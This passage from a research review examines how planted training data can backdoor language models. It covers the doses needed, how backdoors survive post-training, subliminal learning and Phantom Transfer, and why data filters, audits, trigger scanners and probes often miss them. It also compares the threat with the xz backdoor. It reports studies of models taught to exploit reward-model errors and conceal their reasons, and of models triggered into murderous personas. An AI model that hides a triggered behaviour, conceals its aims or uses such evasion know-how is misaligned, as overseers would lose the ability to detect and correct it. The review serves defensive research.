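On a single attempt, the largest model issued the command 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each attempt, about 44% of prompts (1 − (1 − 0.018)³²) would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. The rare string therefore worked repeatedly on a few prompts and never on most, so retrying would help the attacker less than the single-attempt rate suggests.

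Post-training made the backdoor more effective. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after the example answers, 91.3% after the paired answers and 92.7% after the practice tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute the early rise to the example answers, which taught the model the conversation format used in the tests. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated the attack.

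The style of the poisoned documents mattered as much as the trigger. When the documents imitated conversations with a compromised agent, the largest model's success rate with the ordinary trigger was only 3.2%. The 92.7% rate came from documents that stated the link between trigger and payload as fact, in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned reply but not a learned belief. If they are right, filtering out text that looks like a chat transcript would remove only the weaker form of the poison.

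The poisoned models otherwise behaved normally. After post-training, none of them issued the malicious command in response to a standard set of command-line requests. When given the rare-string prompts with the trigger removed, they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models trained without poison never issued it. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

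Larger doses of poison do reduce a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger shares of the data and measured how much worse their models became at predicting clean text. The damage Δ followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share. They proved that if the effect of poison on training were mathematically smooth, *a* would normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In their models, *a* was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. A developer therefore cannot use the visible damage from heavy poisoning to calculate the damage from a light dose.

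Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison with the rare string and the largest model. At 0.1%, the run they used for comparison had a success rate of 20.0%, the highest of the three runs in the table. The rate fell to 0.8% at 0.01%, or 50,000 documents, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The rise at the lowest dose is probably noise, since there was only one run at each of these doses. Without the trigger, the rate on the same tasks was zero.

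Five further runs used 250 documents, the number that had been enough for Souly and colleagues. They covered all three model sizes and both triggers, though not every combination, and all five gave a success rate of 0.0%. These documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held only about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 for Souly and colleagues. A fairer comparison uses 2,500 of the short documents, or about 500,000 tokens. In four runs with that many, the success rate after post-training ranged from 0.0% to 1.4%. A command that must survive post-training seems to need far more poison than gibberish measured before post-training.

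The higher dose of 500,000 documents is a serious obstacle for an outsider. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of attempted web comments reach a finished corpus, so placing that many documents would take about 385 million attempts. An insider who could write to the corpus would have to add only about 400 megabytes of text to the terabytes already there.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

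In Hu and colleagues' main results, attack success rises with model size for both triggers, and they expect leading models to be at least as vulnerable as their own. But they trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, whereas developers train larger models on larger corpora. Souly and colleagues criticised the 2024 study for the same design.

Hu and colleagues trained a few extra models on corpora scaled to model size. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate after post-training was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. One run at each size is not enough to confirm or refute the trend in the main results.

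Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for their biased claims about rival companies, which need no trigger. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and poisoned 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. For each pair of companies, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two statements in each of 20 new pairs, which differed only in the company they favoured. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, a step called instruction tuning, and measured again. The table shows how many percentage points more often models poisoned at the 0.1% dose preferred the attacker's company than clean models did.

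| Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before instruction tuning, all five model sizes absorbed the bias about equally. Afterwards, the larger models kept much less of it, even though they had seen up to 20 times as many poisoned tokens. They had seen more because the corpus grew with the model while the poisoned share stayed fixed. The last two rows differ too little to rank, given the small number of test statements. Claims without question-and-answer labels, the form hardest to filter out, left almost no bias in the two largest models.

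The difference in payload is a likelier explanation for the disagreement than model size alone, since both teams trained models in or near the range of 0.6 to 1.3 billion parameters. A preference for Boeing over Airbus affects answers to ordinary questions, and instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions in general. Clean examples seldom contain a secret trigger, so training on them rarely corrects the behavior that follows one. No one has tested this explanation directly by putting both payloads through the same pipeline.

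The studies also measured the effect differently. Graf and colleagues compared probabilities, which can reveal a bias too weak to change anything the model writes. Hu and colleagues counted malicious commands over 32 attempts, which magnifies a behaviour that appears only occasionally. Graf and colleagues also tested their pretrained models in the same format as the poison, where the effect should be strongest, while Hu and colleagues used a format their models had not yet learned. This difference in format may partly explain the decline in one study and the rise in the other.

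Graf and colleagues also used only one stage of post-training, on chat and safety examples, while Hu and colleagues used three. About half of the ordinary example answers in those three stages taught the model to use a command line, which the payload depends on. That training may have made a planted command easier to produce.

Other experiments do not settle the question. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests model poisoning, in which the attacker supplies a finished model that already contains a backdoor. At first the backdoor fired on every test prompt containing the trigger. After a developer fine-tuned the models on clean examples of software work, it fired on 8% of these prompts at 3 billion parameters, 20% at 7 billion and 7% at 30 billion, with no steady trend by model size. Later training on practice tasks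 with rewards barely changed those rates.

Together, the experiments suggest that larger models learn at least as well as smaller ones from a given amount of poison. How much they retain seems to depend more on the payload and the later training than on model size alone.

### Conditions that remain untested

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's corpus is about 23 times larger, and Hu and colleagues describe the leading models as orders of magnitude larger than their own. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant over a twentyfold increase in data, which is a good reason to expect the pattern to continue somewhat further, but only for attacks that make a model output gibberish. Hu and colleagues call the link between model size and persistence the most consequential open question.

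No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor through mid-training data. Hu and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that it was unknown whether poison added at this stage would persist differently. An insider might find mid-training attractive because the corpus is much smaller and less training follows it. Two studies of ordinary documents added late in training offer indirect evidence.

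In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added 500 million tokens of synthetic text about AI behaviour to the last 9% or the last 1% of base-model training. Adding the text late changed the pretrained model more than spreading it throughout training did. After post-training, it was less clear that adding the text late had a larger effect.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) wrote documents about an imaginary shipping business whose AI dispatcher followed a charter of rules. They gave their largest model, which had 110 billion parameters, 190 million tokens of these documents in mid-training. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples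 (2%) favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

A tendency learned in mid-training lasted when later examples did not contradict it. A backdoor might last for the same reason, since clean post-training data would rarely contradict it if the data did not contain its trigger. Very few contrary examples were enough to reverse the tendency, so an insider with access to post-training data might need to add much less text than one with access only to earlier stages. However, Baines and colleagues tested general motives that were always active, and they used about 450 times as many tokens as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained. Their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, did not respond to mid-training at any dose, which is another sign that larger models learn more from such documents.

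An attacker who knows the pipeline might do better than the attackers in these experiments. Hu and colleagues assumed an outsider who did not know the data mixture, the conversation format or the later training, and whose documents landed at random positions. An insider could know all of this. Banerjee and Aarne expect such knowledge to help, but they have not measured how much.

Zhan and colleagues come closest to measuring how much preparation helps an attacker. Their attacker knew what kind of work the developer would train the model for but had no access to the developer's data. Preparing the backdoored model for that training before release raised the attack's success rate after all post-training from 20% to 76% at 7 billion parameters, and from 8% to 36% at 30 billion.

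The figure for the larger model comes from backdoored versions that solved less than 7% of a set of software-repair tasks. The original model solved 33.7%, so a developer who compared the two would have suspected a fault. This kind of preparation also requires control of the model's parameters, so an insider who could only add documents would have to achieve the same effect through text.

Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command. They do not know whether poisoning could teach a model more flexible behavior, such as adding a different subtle security hole to each program it edits, which is closer to what a patient attacker might want from a coding assistant.

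Nearly all published attacks also work by adding or altering text. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) say that the deletion of training examples has been neglected. An outsider can rarely remove anything from a developer's corpus, but an engineer who maintains a filter can do so by changing one threshold, which would leave no poisoned document to find.

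## How well poisoned data and backdoored models can be detected

A developer who suspects an insider can search the training data for poison or search the finished model for its effects. Fendley and colleagues measure separately how hard an attack is to detect in the data and in the model, because an attack that is hard to detect in one may be easy to detect in the other. For example, documents full of random characters look odd, but the backdoor they create stays hidden until someone enters the trigger.

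### Reading documents at random

If a corpus holds N documents and k of them are poisoned, one random reading misses the poison with probability 1 − k/N. The chance that n random readings include at least one poisoned document is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − k/N)^n

If k of the N documents in a dataset are poisoned, a reviewer must read about 0.69 × N/k documents at random for an even chance of seeing a poisoned one. Suppose an insider plants 250 documents, which was enough for the simple backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. Their largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A reviewer would have to read about 720,000 of them for an even chance of seeing one of the 250. In a dataset of 1 million documents, reading about 2,800 would be enough.

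At a minute per document, a reviewer reading at random would need about six years of full-time work for a 50% chance of finding a poisoned document in the large corpus, and just over a week in the small one. A 95% chance takes a little more than four times as long. Random reading is therefore a realistic check on the small datasets used late in training, but not on a pretraining corpus.

Reviewers will also fail to recognise some of the poison they read. If they recognise only a share r of it, the number of readings needed grows by a factor of 1/r. A reviewer who recognises a tenth of it would need about 28,000 readings in the small dataset. That may be optimistic, because Hu and colleagues' most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing. One example was a note about a routine repair, which a tired reader would have little reason to question.

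People do much better when they know what to look for. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined Poison Fountain, a service that feeds web crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Three of the researchers checked 322 of its documents against a list of four kinds of defect, such as false claims and broken logic. They found at least one defect in 68% of the documents, and their agreement score was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Six language models given the same list scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human judgements. The researchers had the advantage of knowing that every document came from a poisoning service.

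### Screening every document with software

Software can scan the whole corpus, but it has to catch almost every poisoned document. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens and assume that 250 surviving documents are enough for a backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would need to plant 250,000 documents for 250 to survive, which they estimate is 0.00029% of the corpus. If the filter removes 99%, the attacker would need 25,000.

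Such a filter would hinder outsiders far more than insiders, who can add many documents without getting each one through a web crawl. But a larger batch is easier to find by random reading. If a corpus the size of Olmo 3's contained 250,000 poisoned documents, a reviewer would have an even chance of seeing one after reading about 10,700 documents, instead of almost 11 million. The two checks work together only if people sample the text before the filter runs, and neither helps if the insider adds the documents after both checks.

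The rarity of poison also makes false alarms a problem. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal data, which combines text with other media such as images. In tests on 19 poisoned datasets, the filter caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean ones. The best rival filter caught 46.9% and wrongly flagged 23.0%.

If a text filter as accurate as TraceGuard were run on Olmo 3's corpus, it would flag 246 of 250 poisoned documents, along with about 209 million clean ones. Nobody could investigate that many documents, and only one in 850,000 would be poisoned. A developer could instead delete everything the filter flagged and lose 5.4% of the corpus. This would defeat an insider who planted 250 documents but not one who planted 15,600, because about 250 of those would survive. Deleting the flagged documents would also destroy the evidence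 that an insider had done anything.

Published detection rates often come without a false-alarm rate. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveys 21 evaluations of defences against poisoned text that a model looks up while answering, which is a different problem from poisoned training data. Twelve of them gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold the defence would use. The researchers also found that one filter relied heavily on a prefix that the original attackers had put in front of their poisoned passages. Deleting only the prefix raised the share of poisoned passages that the filter missed from 19% to 76%.

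Ordinary data pipelines do worse than purpose-built filters because they are designed to remove low-quality text, not attacks. Zhang and colleagues ran code from Poison Fountain through the public StarCoder2 pipeline, which prepares program code for training and checks its form but not whether it works. The pipeline kept 93.6% of the files, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Filtering reduced the share of audited files with defects only from 66.5% to 65.2%.

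Three web-text pipelines kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of the service's text. They removed it mostly for its technical formatting, and they removed genuine technical documentation for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues also tested three attacks from earlier research, each with a clean version of the same documents. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and sometimes the poisoned version's rate was higher.

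Comparing data with known samples would not help much either. Poison Fountain generates new text for each request, and the 14 of its pages that Common Crawl stored in the first half of 2026 were all different from one another.

Filters built to detect poisoned data can fail even when the dataset is small and the share of poison is high. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics exercises, then tested a language model acting as a judge and several programs that look for unusual examples. Most configurations found none of the poison. A person reading 36 random examples from that mixture would have had about an even chance of seeing a poisoned one, but would probably not have noticed it, because the poisoned examples looked like normal exercises.

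### Poison that looks harmless one document at a time

These filters judge each document by its content, but in 2025 two groups of researchers showed that training can change a model's behaviour even when no single document contains anything objectionable.

Alex Cloud and colleagues called one such effect subliminal learning. According to Banerjee's summary of the experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The student also came to prefer owls, although a reviewer of its training data would have seen only lists of numbers.

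The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. When the researchers trained a Qwen model on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the transfer fell almost to zero. One proposed explanation is that models with the same base start with the same parameters, so a small change in one corresponds to a similar change in the other.

This requirement limits outsiders more than insiders. Outsiders seldom control a copy of the developer's model, but developers often generate training examples with their own earlier models, and an insider who secretly altered one could pass the change on through text that looked ordinary. Only a record of which model wrote each example would show where the change came from.

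The other effect, the inductive backdoor, comes from researchers at Truthful AI, a research organisation, and MATS, a research training programme. In Banerjee's account, they fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, none of which identified him on its own. The model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. In another experiment, they trained a model to behave like the benevolent robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told it the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous robot.

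The training data for the Terminator model contained neither the trigger nor the payload. The model supplied both from what it had already learned about the films, so an attacker who uses this method can choose only triggers and behaviours that the model already associates with each other. Both demonstrations used fine-tuning, in which the chosen examples make up much of the data, so they do not show that a few harmless facts scattered through a pretraining corpus would have the same effect.

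*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) adapted subliminal learning to work between different models. The researchers instructed a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that referred to the target, using about 100 search patterns and a language model that judged each answer three times. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching short answers. Models from other companies that were trained on it often named the target when asked for their favourite country, person or religion, while models trained on clean data almost never did.

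The researchers then tested two filters on this dataset and on older kinds of poison. One looked for unusually frequent words, and the other was a language-model judge. In the "informed" tests, the defender tailored the filter to the known attack.

| Dataset | Filter informed about the attack? | Caught by word filter | Caught by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with an odd trigger word | No | 100% | 100% |
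| Hitler biography facts | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | No | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | Yes | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

On clean data, the uninformed word filter flagged 3.6% of the examples and the uninformed judge flagged 7.8%, so the filters did no better than chance on Phantom Transfer data. After the informed judge removed the examples it flagged, GPT-4.1 still named Ronald Reagan in answer to 64% of the test questions, compared with 80% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data.

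Rewriting every answer with another model helped more. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, but in one case the rate at which GPT-4.1 mini named Reagan fell from 78% to 24%. For the United Kingdom, the same model's rate rose from 36% to 52%, so a developer could not rely on rewriting.

Banerjee and Aarne say they know of no technique that detects inductive backdoors, subliminal learning or Phantom Transfer. The judge's success with the Hitler facts is only a partial exception, because the judge had a description of the attack, which a developer could not write without knowing which attack to expect.

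The strength of the Phantom Transfer attack depended on the share of poisoned data, not on the number of poisoned examples. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. The main experiments used datasets in which every example was poisoned. An insider could not hide this attack in a few hundred documents and would have to control most of a dataset. A data vendor or the person who generates a developer's synthetic examples might be able to do that.

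### Auditing the finished model

A developer can also test the model's behavior instead of inspecting the data. Ordinary benchmarks don't help, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored as well as clean ones. Other tests have a harder time finding a backdoor with an obscure trigger, but Banerjee points out that such a trigger also limits the damage to the places where it appears.

Draganov and colleagues tried several audits on models poisoned with Phantom Transfer. When they asked models directly about their preferences, a second model flagged a problem in 100% of the tests on poisoned models and 30% of the tests on clean ones. The same questions worked much less well when a trigger controlled the preference. Petri, an automated system in which one language model questions another, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

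The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar problem with models that showed their full abilities only when a prompt contained a password. Methods that relied on the models' answers mostly failed to expose the hidden abilities.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested how much an auditor gains from seeing the training data. They trained a model from Anthropic's Claude family on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal its reasons. It also exploited the other five, which no example had taught it to do.

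Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three received its parameters and a sample of its training data, in which one document in 10,000 was invented. The fourth could only send the model questions.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the hidden objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model and data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model and data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
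| 4 | Questions only | More than 70 | No |

Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one subject. The researcher on Team 1 entered a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour, saw that it activated a feature related to errors in reward models, and looked up the training documents that activated that feature most. If the same person had read documents at random, they would have needed about 6,900 for an even chance of seeing an invented one. Marks and colleagues later found that searching for documents with similar meaning could have replaced the autoencoder in this case, but only for someone who already knew roughly what to search for.

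The three successes show what auditors can find in training data under good conditions. The invented documents stated the key facts openly, and they were about 1,500 times as common as 250 poisoned documents would be in Olmo 3's corpus. The odd behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations, without a secret trigger. The auditors knew they were being tested, and the experimenters gave them a sample that still contained the evidence, whereas an insider could try to delete the poisoned documents after training.

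The auditing game cannot rank the methods because it had only four teams, which differed in size. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public version of the model and its datasets in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could do more testing.

### Looking for the trigger inside the model

An auditor with the model's parameters can search for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger or the payload. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for this purpose, which they describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). It relies on their finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

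1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model continue the text, using 510 different settings. The continuations often reproduce training examples, including poisoned ones.
2. It groups similar continuations and picks out the pieces of text that recur in them.
3. It puts each candidate in front of some ordinary questions and scores how the model reacts.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers sharply.

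The score in the third step adds up three signs of a trigger, averaged over the test questions:

L(x) = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement with normal answers

Here x is the candidate, and the Greek letters are weights that the researchers set. "Attention" measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate. It was low for triggers in backdoored models, which processed them almost separately from the question. "Entropy" measures how varied the model's next words could be, and it falls when a trigger forces one answer. The last term is lower when the candidate makes the model's normal answer less likely. A low total therefore suggests that the candidate is a trigger.

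Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 backdoored models whose payload was a fixed sentence, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 21% false-alarm rate would also raise none on 13 models about one time in 20.

The scanner often does not need the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest models, a single piece worked about half the time.

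The scanner relies on some conditions that may not hold for an insider's attack. The researchers planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, which concentrates the poison, but a model trained on billions of documents might not memorise 250 poisoned ones. The scanner's last step used a different test for each of two kinds of payload, so a third kind would need a new test. The researchers say their study did not cover triggers that vary with context.

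*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated samples was related to the backdoor. The test did not use the scanner's full range of settings, so it is evidence against relying on simple sampling, but it does not measure how often the scanner fails.

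*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for triggers without running the model. The method uses a statistic calculated from the parameters to rank every word piece in the model's vocabulary. On two small models, it ranked a piece of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Against an attacker who knew the method, it succeeded in none of 16 attempts. That attacker controlled which parameters changed during training, which an insider who can only add documents cannot do. These failures are therefore more worrying for model poisoning than for data poisoning.

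Other methods monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on that activity, have detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that they rank a triggered case above a normal one more than 99% of the time, even when the probe's training examples did not contain the trigger. A probe can give a warning only when the trigger appears.

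Whether a probe detects a backdoor also depends on what it looks for. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during pretraining, a Latin phrase that made it switch from English to French. Probes for the language of the text still classified it as English through most of the later stages of processing, even though the model was about to write French. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers used sparse autoencoders on similar backdoors and separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they knew the triggers beforehand.

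Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because the attacker's command must eventually appear whatever the trigger was. A developer can confine the agent to an isolated machine, or require a person to approve risky commands. This approach would suit a fixed command like theirs, but would be less useful against an agent that writes slightly weaker code.

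### Rerunning the corpus through the model

Banerjee proposes using this kind of monitoring before release. A developer with a tamper-proof copy of the training data can run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. Since poisoned documents usually contain the trigger, the model should misbehave on some of them, and the developer would learn what the trigger is without having to recognise a poisoned document by reading it. Banerjee reports no experiment testing this.

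Hu and colleagues' results give some support to the assumption that triggers from the training documents would work. Their largest model issued the malicious command on 92.2% of prompts with file paths copied from the poisoned documents and on 92.0% of prompts with new paths. But Hu and colleagues put those paths into realistic requests and did not feed the model the original documents. A rerun might also have to use realistic requests and give an agent a simulated machine to act on.

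A monitor that wrongly flagged one document in a million would raise about 3,900 false alarms on Olmo 3's corpus, few enough for people to check. Several alarms involving the same unusual phrase would stand out. But the monitor needs a definition of misbehaviour. Banerjee thinks this may be acceptable because only a few kinds of backdoor are truly dangerous. Insecure code is one, and a subtle security hole is much harder to recognise than a command that contacts an unknown server.

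Reading text takes a model roughly a third of the computation needed to train on it, so one pass over the corpus would add about a third to the computation used for pretraining. The model would also have to respond. If it wrote 100 tokens for each of Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents, the monitor would have to check 387 billion tokens.

The proposal also depends on an accurate copy of the model's training data, including any poison. A copy sealed before an insider added poisoned documents would lack the trigger, as would one from which the insider later removed them. The safest time to make the copy is therefore when the data enters training.

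Banerjee and Aarne describe a fuller record, which would save the data, parameters and random settings at each training step. They expect it to require too much storage to be practical, and they want research into training runs that an auditor could repeat exactly.

Even a perfect record would not expose every attack. An inductive backdoor's trigger need not appear in the poisoned documents, though a common trigger such as the year 1984 would appear elsewhere in the corpus. A preference acquired through subliminal learning has no trigger. If an insider deleted documents instead of adding them, there would be nothing to rerun.

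A developer could start with the smaller datasets. Olmo 3's mid-training and post-training data total about 145 billion tokens, or 2.4% of the size of its pretraining corpus. Rerunning only those would take far less compute and would cover the stages where an insider's documents make up the largest share of the data, but it could miss a backdoor planted in pretraining.

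## Where the comparison between xz and training data holds and where it breaks

Five months after Freund's disclosure, Stephen Magill (2024) of the software company Sonatype gave a conference talk, *Attacks from Wonderland*, that compared the xz backdoor with a compiler backdoor the programmer Ken Thompson described in 1984 and with the poisoning of AI models. He said that all three exploit files people have to trust but cannot read: a compiled program in Thompson's case, a compressed test file in xz, and the model's parameters in AI. He added that attackers had demonstrated this pattern in ordinary software, while people were only discussing it for AI. Researchers have since planted working backdoors through pretraining data, though only in small experimental models.

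An insider who poisons a corpus hides the attack one step earlier than in Magill's comparison, in documents that anyone with access can open and read, so the match with xz is looser than it first appears.

The xz attack proves that a stranger can earn the right to publish a library on which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend, a count that Enyedi (2026) cites in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*. Applying a lesson from xz to training data requires identifying what caused the result in xz and checking whether the same cause exists in training. If a different cause produces the same result, the warning still applies, but the remedy may not work.

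### Unreadable files and unread documents

Reviewers could not have read the malicious xz test files, whereas reviewers of a training corpus could understand almost any document in it but will never open most of them.

The best argument for the comparison is that people expect both xz's test files and web training data to contain strange material. The xz test folder existed to hold damaged archives, so nobody questioned another one. Web corpora already contain so much garbled text, broken code and false claims that one more odd page doesn't stand out.

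The xz backdoor and poisoned training data need different remedies. A rule requiring an explanation for every unreadable file would have covered the few in the xz project, but it would do nothing for a corpus of billions of readable documents. A corpus is also easier to examine once someone suspects poisoning, because an engineer who learns a trigger phrase can search every document for it. A search of the xz repository would have found nothing, because the attackers had compressed and encrypted their code.

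The comparison is close again for data that looks harmless one document at a time. A reviewer learns as little from reading the number sequences that passed a preference from one model to another as from reading the bytes of an xz test file.

### Training does the work of the build script

The xz attackers also had to hide an altered helper file, which extracted the machine code from the test files. This file was the easiest part to catch because it was readable text and differed from the public original. A poisoned document needs no helper because training processes it like any other document, so a reviewer who reads all the training code will find nothing wrong there.

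An attacker who poisons training data can be less certain of the result than the xz attackers were. Compiling the same files with the same tools gives nearly the same program each time, so the xz attackers could test their work privately before publishing it. Training is much less predictable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, three runs with the same recipe and amount of poison ended with success rates between 24% and 84%. An outsider cannot rehearse a large company's training run. An insider can test poison on the small models that developers train to try out data mixtures, but results on a small model only imperfectly predict results on a large one.

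The timing of the two attacks is a closer parallel. In both, people who knew nothing of the attack completed it by doing their normal work. The files in the xz repository did nothing until honest packagers built the release, and Hu and colleagues' backdoor reached its full strength only after clean post-training.

### The copy people reviewed and the copy people used

Developers read the code in the xz repository, but distributions built xz from the release tarball. Training has a similar gap. The people who approve a dataset usually see a description, some samples and test scores, while training programs load large files in which software has converted the text into token numbers and shuffled it. These files normally differ from the approved dataset, just as tarballs normally differed from repositories, so the differences do not arouse suspicion.

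However, anyone could download both versions of xz and compare them, as Freund did. With a commercial model, the approved dataset and the files loaded for training stay inside the company. Users receive only the parameters or a service that runs them, and cannot reconstruct the list of training documents from either. Even for Olmo 3, whose developers published their corpus, an outsider would have to repeat the training to confirm that the model learned from exactly those files.

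An insider's addition to the loaded files is therefore harder for outsiders to find than the xz backdoor was. It could be easier for the company to find, because one team controls both copies and could compare them automatically if the company keeps a record of what it loaded.

### Volunteers, employees and the people between them

Jia Tan was known only by a name and an email address, whereas an employee of an AI developer has a contract, a verified identity and an account that records activity. Lins and colleagues note that the threat of legal action may deter some dishonest employees, but they consider this protection rather weak because a careful attacker will always leave room for an innocent explanation. Poisoned documents make this easier, since an engineer who adds a bad batch of web text can blame the quality of text on the web.

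Size also protects an organisation. According to Magill, around the time of the xz disclosure the OpenJS Foundation found that people had been sending its projects similar messages, complaining about slow responses and recommending a new maintainer. The foundation supports widely used JavaScript software such as Node.js and jQuery. Its projects had more maintainers and more money than xz, and the people who received the messages grew suspicious and refused. A large AI developer is more like OpenJS than like Lasse Collin, who maintained xz alone and unpaid.

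Jia Tan needed more than a year of useful work to gain commit rights to xz, while a newly hired data engineer may be able to change datasets within weeks. Employees who work under their real names can also still commit misconduct. Tian Keyu, the ByteDance intern, admitted to sabotaging a colleague's training runs.

The closest counterparts to Jia Tan work outside the AI companies. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from external contractors, whom adversaries could infiltrate. Small groups also maintain public datasets that large developers copy. Someone could spend two years fixing errors in such a dataset, become one of its maintainers and then add poisoned documents to a new version. The difference between software and data doesn't matter to this kind of attack, so the lesson about earned trust applies almost unchanged.

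### A private key and a password

The xz backdoor accepted commands only from the holder of one private key. Investigators who reverse-engineered the code could see how it checked each message but still could not use the backdoor.

A backdoor learned from ordinary poisoned documents works more like a password, because anyone who discovers the trigger can use it, including a rival or a company testing its own model. The trigger also works only some of the time. In Hu and colleagues' attack, anyone can set off the backdoor by accident, but only the attacker decides what the downloaded script does.

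Could an insider use poisoned data to build something as exclusive as the xz backdoor? Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this is impossible for a large class of attacks. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and teaches it to a model through examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger". Call the set of examples S. After training, anyone can find out how the model classifies an input x by checking whether the backdoor fires:

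h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Here Train(S) is the trained model, and B is 1 if the backdoor fires on x and 0 otherwise. If the attack works, h agrees with the secret rule on almost every input, so the training procedure has learned the rule from the examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. An attacker therefore cannot teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples.

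Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was 512 or more. The attacker and defender each trained a model on the same number of labelled examples, including 10,000 triggers. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models on new lists, where random guessing would score 50%.

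| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: one secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard: secret weights for all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorised the examples without learning the rule.

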